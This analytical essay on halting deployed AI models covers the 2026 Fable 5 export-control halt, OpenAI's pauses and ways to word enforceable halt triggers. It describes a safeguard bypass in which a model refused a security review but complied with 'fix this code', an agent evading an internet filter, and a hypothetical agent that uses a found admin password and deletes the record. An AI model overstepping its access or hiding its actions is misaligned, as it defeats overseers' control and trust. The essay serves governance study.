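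The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. DW, citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant bypasses, and to set aside computing power for joint research. This resembles what usually happens after a company breaks a loan covenant, when the lender uses its power to obtain closer supervision and then lets the company carry on.

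Perez points out that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based return. In this case the stages came out of negotiation. In his first letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a license but said only that the requirement would last "until further notice". Meanwhile, an official had told Axios that the model should stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's own security systems were stronger. Fixing the bypass would not have met that condition, so Anthropic could not tell from the public statements what it had to do to end the halt.

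The halt also took a tool away from people defending computer systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that several allied governments and companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own networks.

### The evidence about the bypass

The most detailed outside account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual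 steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris thinks the model was doing ordinary defensive work and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her view. Anthropic chose to show her the report, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

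Anthropic's fuller account of June 30 adds that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. This may be the same work that Moussouris describes as testing repairs. Programmers often test a repair by attempting the attack it should prevent, and an attacker could use the same code on a system without the repair.

Anthropic also tested whether other models could reproduce the findings. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers could have obtained everything they got from Fable 5 from other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the comparison covers only this technique, so it does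 not rule out someone finding a more dangerous one.

If weaker models offer the same help, halting Fable 5 does little to stop attackers, because they can switch. Restricting the other models as well would address this and fit Jassy's warning about the whole industry, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no such plans. It is hard to see why this bypass called for an emergency halt if officials were willing to leave the same abilities available in other products.

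By October, the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to Perez. It did not publish Lutnick's letter either, which Bloomberg obtained and published on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The public has had to rely on Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions of the Amazon report. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade him to restore access and who would decide.

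Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, partly explained the basis for the order at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

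If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the body that Kessler named thought highly of the same safeguards the government had found inadequate. Both statements can be true, because CAISI may have reached its view after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Publishing the evaluation, even without the attack details, would have shown whether either explanation was right.

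### What an independent checker could have settled

Several of the disputed points were factual. An independent checker of the kind described earlier could have settled some of them quickly, given the Amazon report and access to both models.

| Question | How a checker could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the technique get past Fable 5's safeguards? | Send the same requests to the released version |
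| Do weaker models give the same help? | Send the same requests to those models |
| Is the technique narrow? | Try it on many other hacking tasks; one success would show that it is broader, but failures could not prove that it is narrow |
| Does the new classifier stop it? | Repeat the technique, with variations that Anthropic has not seen |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Read the messages and interview the people on the calls |
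| Is the remaining danger acceptable? | No test can answer this |

The second question probably mattered most. Anthropic's main defense was that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and anyone with the exact requests could have tested this on publicly available models. The test might have taken a day or two, far longer than the 90 minutes officials allowed but much shorter than the halt.

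A checker would have helped less in deciding how much danger to accept. In the example of the 100 warnings, the regulator halts a model when the chance of danger is above about 2 percent, while the developer waits until it is above 34 percent. If a checker put the chance at 10 percent and both sides believed it, they would still disagree. Society's threshold of 5 percent would support a halt, but somebody has to make and answer for the judgments behind that number, which are how much harm to expect from an attack and how much to value the model's benefits.

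Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. An evaluator could test much of this. The scale would have given both sides a common way to describe the Amazon finding in June, but a score does not determine when a model should go offline. The companies drafting the scale also sell models or invest in developers, so they have an interest in how that is decided.

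### The export-control order and its legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, can privately tell a company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

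*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation covers only certain countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including close allies.

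More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the model's weights, but it fits ordinary users poorly because they only receive answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

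The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed that existing law did not cover remote access, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to it.

One possible reply for the government, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were unreliable, which was in dispute.

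The other reply is that access can gradually give away the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on a very large number of the model's answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the bureau's rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

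The House members also asked whether the department had followed the steps the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, including public notice and consultation among agencies. Kessler told the July hearing that an "is informed" letter did not need interagency review. If a court accepted that, the department could halt any model that foreigners use, and it would not have to consult another agency or the public first.

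Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The doubts seem strongest for ordinary users, who made up nearly all of the people the order affected.

No court had ruled on the controls by the time the halt ended. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide that question.

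Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours, since ignoring it could have led to criminal charges. A halt order can work even if a court would later overturn it. The threat may also affect companies that never receive one. Kessler told the House that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Perez notes that the same order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

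OpenAI cooperated before any order arrived. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. Because OpenAI delayed a launch rather than halting a public product, far fewer people lost something they were already using.

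### Pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI has also halted models on its own initiative. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had paused a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time without help, which it had deployed inside the company. The model counts as deployed even though the public never had access to it. The pause was much harder to confirm than the withdrawal of Fable 5. Anthropic's customers could see that the service had stopped, but nobody outside OpenAI had been using its model, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account.

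The July pause is weak evidence that a developer would halt a commercial product, because the paused model was internal and had no paying customers. In the example of the 100 warnings, the developer might lose only 2 instead of 10 from a false halt of an internal model. Its threshold for halting would then fall from 34 percent to 2/(2 + 19), or about 10 percent. An internal model may also damage the developer's own systems first, which would lower the threshold further. A company could therefore halt an internal model but keep a profitable public one running after the same warning.

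In September OpenAI announced a broader pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

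Only the pause in inference is a halt as defined here. Suspending inference with tools limits what a deployed model can do, much as revoking an agent's passwords does. Pausing training stops a model from changing and may prevent accidents during training, but copies already in use keep running as before. Headlines about a training pause could therefore mislead readers about how much had changed for the models people were using.

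Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had announced the September pause, but they could confirm much less about how the company carried it out. To do so, they would have needed to know which models OpenAI counted among its most capable, what it counted as a tool and whether any work continued under an exception. Customers might notice if a public product lost its tools, but not if an internal agent kept them. Press coverage left even the reason for the pause unclear. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

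OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company itself would decide when it had met that condition, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the pause has ended. The end of the Fable 5 halt was easy to confirm because Lutnick publicly withdrew the order and customers could use the model again. An evaluator inside OpenAI could provide similar confirmation if the company let it see which models were running and publish its findings.

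### A wider set of incidents

These cases involve two leading companies and models that could be stopped at a central point. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database covers many more kinds of system and found no stop in about 80 percent of incidents. When a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or systems that act on their own.

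This pattern is plausible. A company can usually switch off an unfair screening tool or a system that spreads false content, but often nobody outside the company has the right to make it do so. A machine may injure someone before anyone can intervene, whatever the law allows. An agent can spread its work across several services, so closing one may not stop it.

The breakdown by kind of harm depends on the same uncertain coding as the study's totals. The study also starts from reported harms, and a developer that stops a model before it hurts anyone may leave none to report, so the share of dangerous systems that are stopped could be higher than the data suggest. Needless halts are missing for the same reason. If Anthropic is right that the Fable 5 bypass harmed nobody, that halt would not belong in a catalog of AI harms, although it affected more people than most of the incidents listed there.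 The study can therefore help explain missed halts, but it cannot show how often regulators or companies stop safe models.

A developer can also miss a halt when it has the authority and technology to act. After the alert of June 27, OpenAI could have stopped its hacking test, but its staff misjudged the warning. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted within a day of hearing about a warning, but the public still cannot tell whether officials judged it correctly.

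## Drafting a trigger that can be enforced

A law or contract can define the grounds for a halt as either a precise rule or a broad standard. A rule might allow a halt "if the model uses a password that nobody issued to it", while a standard might allow one "if the model becomes unreasonably dangerous". The rule is easier to apply, but it covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain the choice between precise rules and vague standards by when the costs arise. A precise rule costs more to draft, because the drafters have to foresee what might happen and agree on what should follow. A vague standard costs more to litigate, because a court has to work out what it means for the events in question. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight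 to believe. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must first decide whether weight matters at all.

Whether a precise trigger is worth its extra drafting cost depends on how likely a dispute is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise trigger costs 30 to draft and nothing to enforce, while a vague one costs 5 to draft and 200 to litigate if there is a dispute. The vague trigger is then cheaper on average if the chance of a dispute is below 12.5 percent. A statute that covers many models will probably lead to many disputes, which is a reason to prefer precise rules. But AI models change quickly, and a court applying a vaguer standard can use knowledge that the drafters did not have.

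Scott and Triantis also question the sharp line economists draw between facts a court can verify and facts it cannot. A civil court compares the evidence each side offers and decides which account is more likely, rather than investigating the truth for itself. In the earlier example of the agent that tried 400 times to open forbidden files, a judge could therefore rule on whether the model was dangerous by choosing the more persuasive expert. The ruling would be expensive and quite possibly wrong. It would also be slow, so a standard is better suited to reviewing a halt afterwards than to starting one within hours.

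Vagueness can also make a trigger harder to game. A developer that knows which test counts can train its model to pass that test and neglect everything else. If a court might look at any of several measures, the developer has more reason to make the model safe, since a safer model should do better on all of them. Scott and Triantis call this "blurring the target". They cite baseball contracts, which seldom pay players per home run, because a player might then try for one when the team needed something else. Bonuses for being named most valuable player are more common, because the judges consider the player's whole performance.

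They are fairly confident that companies will find a sensible mix of rules and standards, but less so about legislatures, where many people with different aims have to agree. They may be too hopeful even about companies. In *Rational Contract Design* (2023), Thomas objects that their theory ignores how negotiations usually go and that practicing lawyers have hardly heard of it.

### What merger contracts show

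Lawyers have argued for decades over one vague trigger, the material-adverse-effect (or material-adverse-change) clause in merger agreements. The clause lets the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" between the signing of the agreement and the completion of the purchase, which can be months apart. Like a halt trigger, it gives one side the right to stop something when conditions have become bad enough, and the two sides are likely to disagree about whether they have.

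CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) reports that the definitions have nearly tripled in average length over two decades, and argues that this customizing is wasteful and that standardized clauses would work as well. The extra length has not made the clauses precise. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Designing Cost-Effective Litigation Through Contract Structure* (2017) notes that what triggers one is still largely unclear, so a court has to look at the context.

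*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) shows that vague terms can be useful even when they lead to costly disputes and more precise wording is available. One reason is that litigation costs can act as "an information screen". A buyer that expects an expensive fight will claim a material adverse effect only when it has good reason to think there has been one.

For halts, such a screen would work much like making the regulator pay damages. In the example of the 100 warnings, a litigation cost of 5.7 per halt would raise the regulator's threshold from about 2 percent to society's threshold of 5 percent, but a regulator that knew only the average danger would still halt every time. The cost discourages weak claims only if the regulator can tell which claims are weak and the officials who order a halt are affected by it.

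The leading case shows how hard a vague trigger can be to prove. In 2017 the German company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn reaffirmed its forecast for the year on the day of signing, and then its results collapsed. Akorn blamed unexpected competition and the loss of a key contract. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, Fresenius's managers came to suspect a material adverse effect, but their lawyers were unsure they could meet the high burden of proof. An anonymous whistleblower then wrote to Fresenius, whose investigation found serious problems with the data Akorn had used to satisfy drug regulators.

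In April 2018, Fresenius ended its agreement to buy Akorn, and Akorn sued to force the purchase. The court ruled for Fresenius on October 1. *Analyzing Akorn* (Bookout and Micheletti, 2018) lists three separate grounds for the ruling: Akorn's assurances had been inaccurate, it had broken its promises about how it would run the business, and it had suffered a material adverse effect.

Before *Akorn v. Fresenius*, no Delaware court had ever found a material adverse effect (MAE), and many deal lawyers had come to believe none ever would, Slack and Glasser (2018) report in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*. The buyer has the burden of proof and the threshold is still high, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Finally Finds An MAE*. Slack and Glasser expect the ruling to give buyers more leverage to renegotiate the price, so an MAE clause can have an effect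 without a trial.

*Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, treats the length of the judge's 246-page opinion as a sign of the trouble vague terms cause, and advises using them only where a specific term is impossible. The case took more than five months even on an expedited schedule, though much of the evidence was ordinary financial accounts. Evidence about an AI model's behavior would usually be harder to interpret, and a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in five months.

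A halt law should not copy the exclusion these clauses usually make for downturns that affect a whole industry. The buyer has accepted that risk, but the public has not agreed to bear a danger merely because several companies' models share it. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a similar argument, that other models could do the same things.

### Ways of wording a trigger

Between a bare rule and a bare standard, a drafter can limit what the court has to decide. A list of proxies does this by naming facts that appear in records:

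> The regulator may halt the model if the model uses a password nobody issued to it, is still running ten minutes after a shutdown instruction, or alters its own logs.

An official can act on such a list within hours, and a judge can check it later. But a list can omit warning signs, and this one would not cover a model that persuaded an employee to issue it a password. Courts tend to treat a list as complete. Scott and Triantis cite a Virginia case in which the court held that "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" did not include turkeys.

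Adding a general phrase to a list of examples may not help much, because courts often read the phrase as covering only things of the same kind. A Missouri lease let the landlord evict a tenant "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. An appeals court held that keeping a dog was not good cause. Drafters can avoid this reading by writing "including but not limited to" before the examples, but this makes the list less certain.

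A second technique makes the developer's failure to cooperate the trigger:

> If the developer does not deliver the records listed in Schedule A within 48 hours of a request, the regulator may suspend the model until the developer delivers them.

If the trigger is a missed deadline for producing records, the court only has to check whether the listed records arrived on time, and need not understand the model. A developer with something to hide also has more to lose by staying silent. But a late report is weak evidence of danger, and officials can abuse the trigger by demanding something nobody could produce in time, such as a fix for a bypass within 90 minutes. The law should therefore set the list of records and the minimum time, so that an official cannot change them during a dispute.

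Building contracts have long relied on an expert's finding. The owner makes the final payment when the architect certifies that the work is complete, and a court normally accepts the certificate unless someone shows fraud, bias or mistake. The equivalent for a model might be:

> The regulator may suspend the model if the named evaluator certifies that the chance of serious harm is above 5 percent.

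When a building contract makes payment depend on an architect's certificate, the judge has to check only the certificate, and an architect who wants more work has reason to be impartial. But experts can be unreasonable. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a New York case from 1921, an architect refused a certificate because the builder had used pipe from a different manufacturer than the contract named. The court ordered payment anyway because the defect was trivial. A trigger that depends on an expert also needs a deadline and a substitute, or it fails when the expert is slow or unavailable.

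Another approach is to have the court examine the regulator's grounds for acting and not the danger itself:

> The regulator may suspend the model if it believes, on reasonable grounds that it records at the time, that the model poses a serious danger.

Many loan agreements work this way. The lender may demand early repayment if it believes in good faith that the borrower may not repay, and good faith means being honest and following reasonable commercial standards. The test allows action before any harm occurs, and a court can assess written reasons much more easily than it can assess a model. If this test had applied in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have halted Fable 5 with a letter that gave no explanation.

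But ignorance can make a belief reasonable. The uninformed regulator in the example of the 100 warnings would pass the test every time and still make 80 needless halts. The clause should also require the regulator to examine the developer's records before ordering a halt, unless the developer withholds them. A dishonest official can still write down respectable reasons for a political decision, just as a lender might claim to be worried when it only wants to lend the money again at a higher rate.

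A presumption can shift the burden of proof to the side that has the evidence. Scott and Triantis describe a shipper that hands goods in good condition to one carrier and receives them damaged from another. The court presumes that the second carrier caused the damage, and that carrier has to prove otherwise. For a model, the wording might be:

> If the model has used a password that nobody issued to it, the court shall presume that the model is dangerous unless the developer proves otherwise.

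As written, this could let a model back into use while the risk is still too high. In an ordinary civil case, a party only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. After a middling warning the chance of danger is 20 percent, so the developer could honestly prove that its model is probably safe, and the model would return to use at four times society's threshold. Some contracts require "clear and convincing evidence" instead, which is stricter, but an 80 percent likelihood might still be enough. It would be better to make the developer prove something narrower, such as that it has found what caused the behavior and that an outside tester could not reproduce it. Some harmless models would then stay offline because nobody can find the cause.

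The last technique matches the strength of the measure to the strength of the evidence:

> After one verified alert, the regulator may cut off the model's access to outside tools for up to seven days. It may suspend the model only after an expert finding.

Suppose a restriction causes society a loss of 1 if the model is safe and prevents half of the 190 in harm if it is dangerous. The restriction is worth imposing once the chance of danger is just over 1 percent, compared with 5 percent for a full halt, so a much weaker proxy is enough to justify it. An official could misuse this lower threshold by imposing one short restriction after another until they amounted to a shutdown. A restriction can also miss the danger, since cutting off a model's tools does not stop it from giving users instructions for an attack.

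These techniques work better together, and loan agreements already combine several. They list specific defaults, such as letting the insurance lapse on important assets, and add a general clause, triggered by the lender's good-faith worry, to cover what the list misses. A court can use the list to see what kind of worry the parties had in mind, and the general clause to understand the list's purpose.

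### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, contained the closest thing to such a trigger in a major AI contract. Under one clause, important commercial rights to use and profit from OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause is a useful example of drafting, but it did not give either company authority to halt a model.

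The original 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard, because someone has to decide which work counts and what outperforming humans means. OpenAI's board could make that decision and then cut off Microsoft's access to new technology, as Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati explain in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if its own board found that it had reached AGI.

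OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a more concrete test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Despite the specific figure, the test required a forecast of the profits the systems could generate, not a count of profits already earned, and two accountants could easily disagree about that forecast.

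Profits already earned would have been easy to audit, but they could come years after the technology. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence because it depends on prices and competitors, and a halt trigger based on a model's revenue would have the same fault.

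In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on the outcome, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside programmers also depended on AGI.

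The panel limited OpenAI's power to declare AGI too early, but as announced, it would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. That was reasonable when OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI. A halt clause could not work this way, because a developer that wanted to keep its model running would not declare it dangerous. The regulator or the expert must be able to start the inquiry.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. It also said Microsoft's license through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the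 start of 2025.

Two rich companies with expert lawyers tried a broad standard, a financial proxy and a panel, then settled on fixed dates and a cap. They said they wanted more predictability, though they had other commercial reasons to renegotiate. Dates are the easiest triggers to enforce. They suit payments and can limit how long a halt lasts, but they cannot show when a halt should begin.

### Contracts with customers

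A halt affects customers who had no part in the decision, so their contracts should set out what happens, starting with notice. A developer retiring an old model can warn customers months ahead, but warning them before an emergency halt could give an attacker time to finish. A contract could promise 60 days' notice of a planned withdrawal and an explanation within 24 hours after an emergency halt.

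A second clause can provide a fallback:

> If the developer halts the model, it will offer an earlier model that does not share the suspected fault, at no higher price.

The trigger's wording about the suspected fault matters because models built on the same base, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, may share that fault. Customers should test the earlier model before they have to switch to it, because software built for one model may work badly with another.

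A good fallback also makes the developer more willing to halt. Suppose that in the example of the 100 warnings, a fallback kept enough customers that the developer would lose 4 instead of 10 from a false halt. The developer's threshold for halting would fall from 34 percent to 4/(4 + 19), or about 17 percent, so it would halt after the middling warnings without an order from the regulator.

Liability is harder to settle. Most commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot perform because of war, strikes, government regulation or other events beyond its control. A government's halt order seems to qualify, but a customer could argue that the developer's own weak safeguards caused the order and were within its control.

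Excusing the developer only when the government orders the halt would create a bad incentive. Suppose it owed customers another 5 whenever it halted a safe model on its own initiative. Its loss from a false halt would rise to 15 and its threshold to about 44 percent, and it would often do better to wait for an order. The contract should treat both kinds of halt alike:

> A halt is not a breach if the government orders it or the developer makes it in good faith for safety. The developer will refund fees for the period of the halt, and will owe further damages only if it broke its testing or reporting duties.

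The customer then bears some of the loss from a false halt. Large customers may insist on more compensation, or buy insurance. "Good faith" is also vague, and a developer short of computing power might describe an ordinary outage as a safety measure. Requiring developers to report every safety halt to the regulator would discourage this.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines most of the techniques. Its numbers are invented, and a real statute would need more definitions.

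1. The regulator may act under this clause if the model, or any version derived from it, uses a password or similar key that nobody authorized it to use.
2. The regulator may then order the developer to cut off the model's access to outside tools for up to seven days.
3. Within 24 hours, the developer must give the named evaluator the version of the model involved, its logs and written reasoning for the previous 30 days, and access to the staff who run it. The seven days begin only when it has done so.
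4. Before the seven days end, the evaluator must estimate the chance that the model would cause serious harm if it returned to full use. If the estimate is above 5 percent, the regulator may suspend the model. If it is not, the restriction ends at once. A court may set the finding aside only for fraud, bias or clear mistake.
5. A suspension expires after 60 days unless the evaluator makes a new finding above 5 percent.
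6. The model may return sooner if the developer has corrected the cause and the evaluator, using tests that the developer has not seen, lowers its estimate to 5 percent or less. Access to tools returns last.

Because the first step causes little loss, the proxy can be sensitive. In the example of the 100 warnings, suppose a proxy appears after half of the mild warnings and 95 percent of the middling ones, and the developer still halts the model after the most serious warnings. If the proxy led straight to a full halt, the average loss would be about 6.3, worse than the 4.91 from the more selective trigger used earlier. If it led instead to a restriction, with a loss of 1 when the model is safe, and then to a review by an evaluator who is right nine times in ten, the average loss would fall to about 4.3.

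The clause would also have to handle false alarms. Suppose a retailer uses a model as an agent to pay invoices, and its staff accidentally leave a password off the list of those the agent may use. The agent uses that password on Monday morning, and the regulator orders the developer to cut off the model's tools. When the records arrive on Tuesday, the evaluator sees that the agent had used the same password every week, finds the mistake in the list and puts the chance of serious harm at 1 percent. The tools return on Wednesday. The retailer has paid its invoices by hand for two days, and other customers have lost their tools as well, but everyone could still use the model to answer questions.

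In the second case, a company asks an agent to compile sales figures. The agent finds a folder locked, searches old emails for an administrator's password, uses it and deletes the record of doing so. The developer blames the customer's settings. The regulator issues the same first order as it did for the retailer, because the verifiable fact is the same. But when the evaluator gives the model 200 similar tasks with locked folders, the model searches for a password in 38 and hides what it did in 11. The evaluator puts the chance of serious harm at 30 percent, and the regulator suspends the model.

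The developer retrains the model, which then passes all 200 of the original tasks. On 200 new ones it still hides its actions 4 times, so the suspension continues. After a second correction, the evaluator finds no concealment in 600 new tasks. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, so the model returns without tools first. A judge might have to decide whether anyone had authorized the password, whether the records arrived on time and whether the evaluator was biased, but not whether the model is dangerous.

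Both sides could still game the clause. A developer could authorize its agents in advance to use any password they find, so the first condition would never apply. The regulator could require narrow authorizations, but then more innocent mistakes would set off the trigger. A developer could also keep fewer logs, since nobody can prove an agent used a password if no log shows it. If the developer handed over most but not all of the records, the two sides might argue about whether the seven days had begun. The model would have no tools during that argument, so the developer would have reason to settle it unless the missing records would hurt it more than the delay.

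The regulator could use a series of small incidents to keep a model from using tools for months. A limit of, say, 21 days of restriction a year without an adverse finding would prevent that, but it would also protect a model that kept showing real warning signs which the evaluator misjudged. Most of the pressure would fall on the evaluator, because everything after the first week depends on its estimate. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could report 4 percent where another would report 6, and no court could show that either number was wrong.

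The first condition also would not cover a bypass like the one in Fable 5, because the model uses nobody's password. Adding "or a user bypasses its safeguards" would cover that case, but users find bypasses so often that the regulator could restrict almost any model at almost any time. A stricter filter on requests would also be a better first response to a bypass than cutting off tools. A usable law would need several clauses like this one, each pairing a kind of warning with a restriction that suits it.
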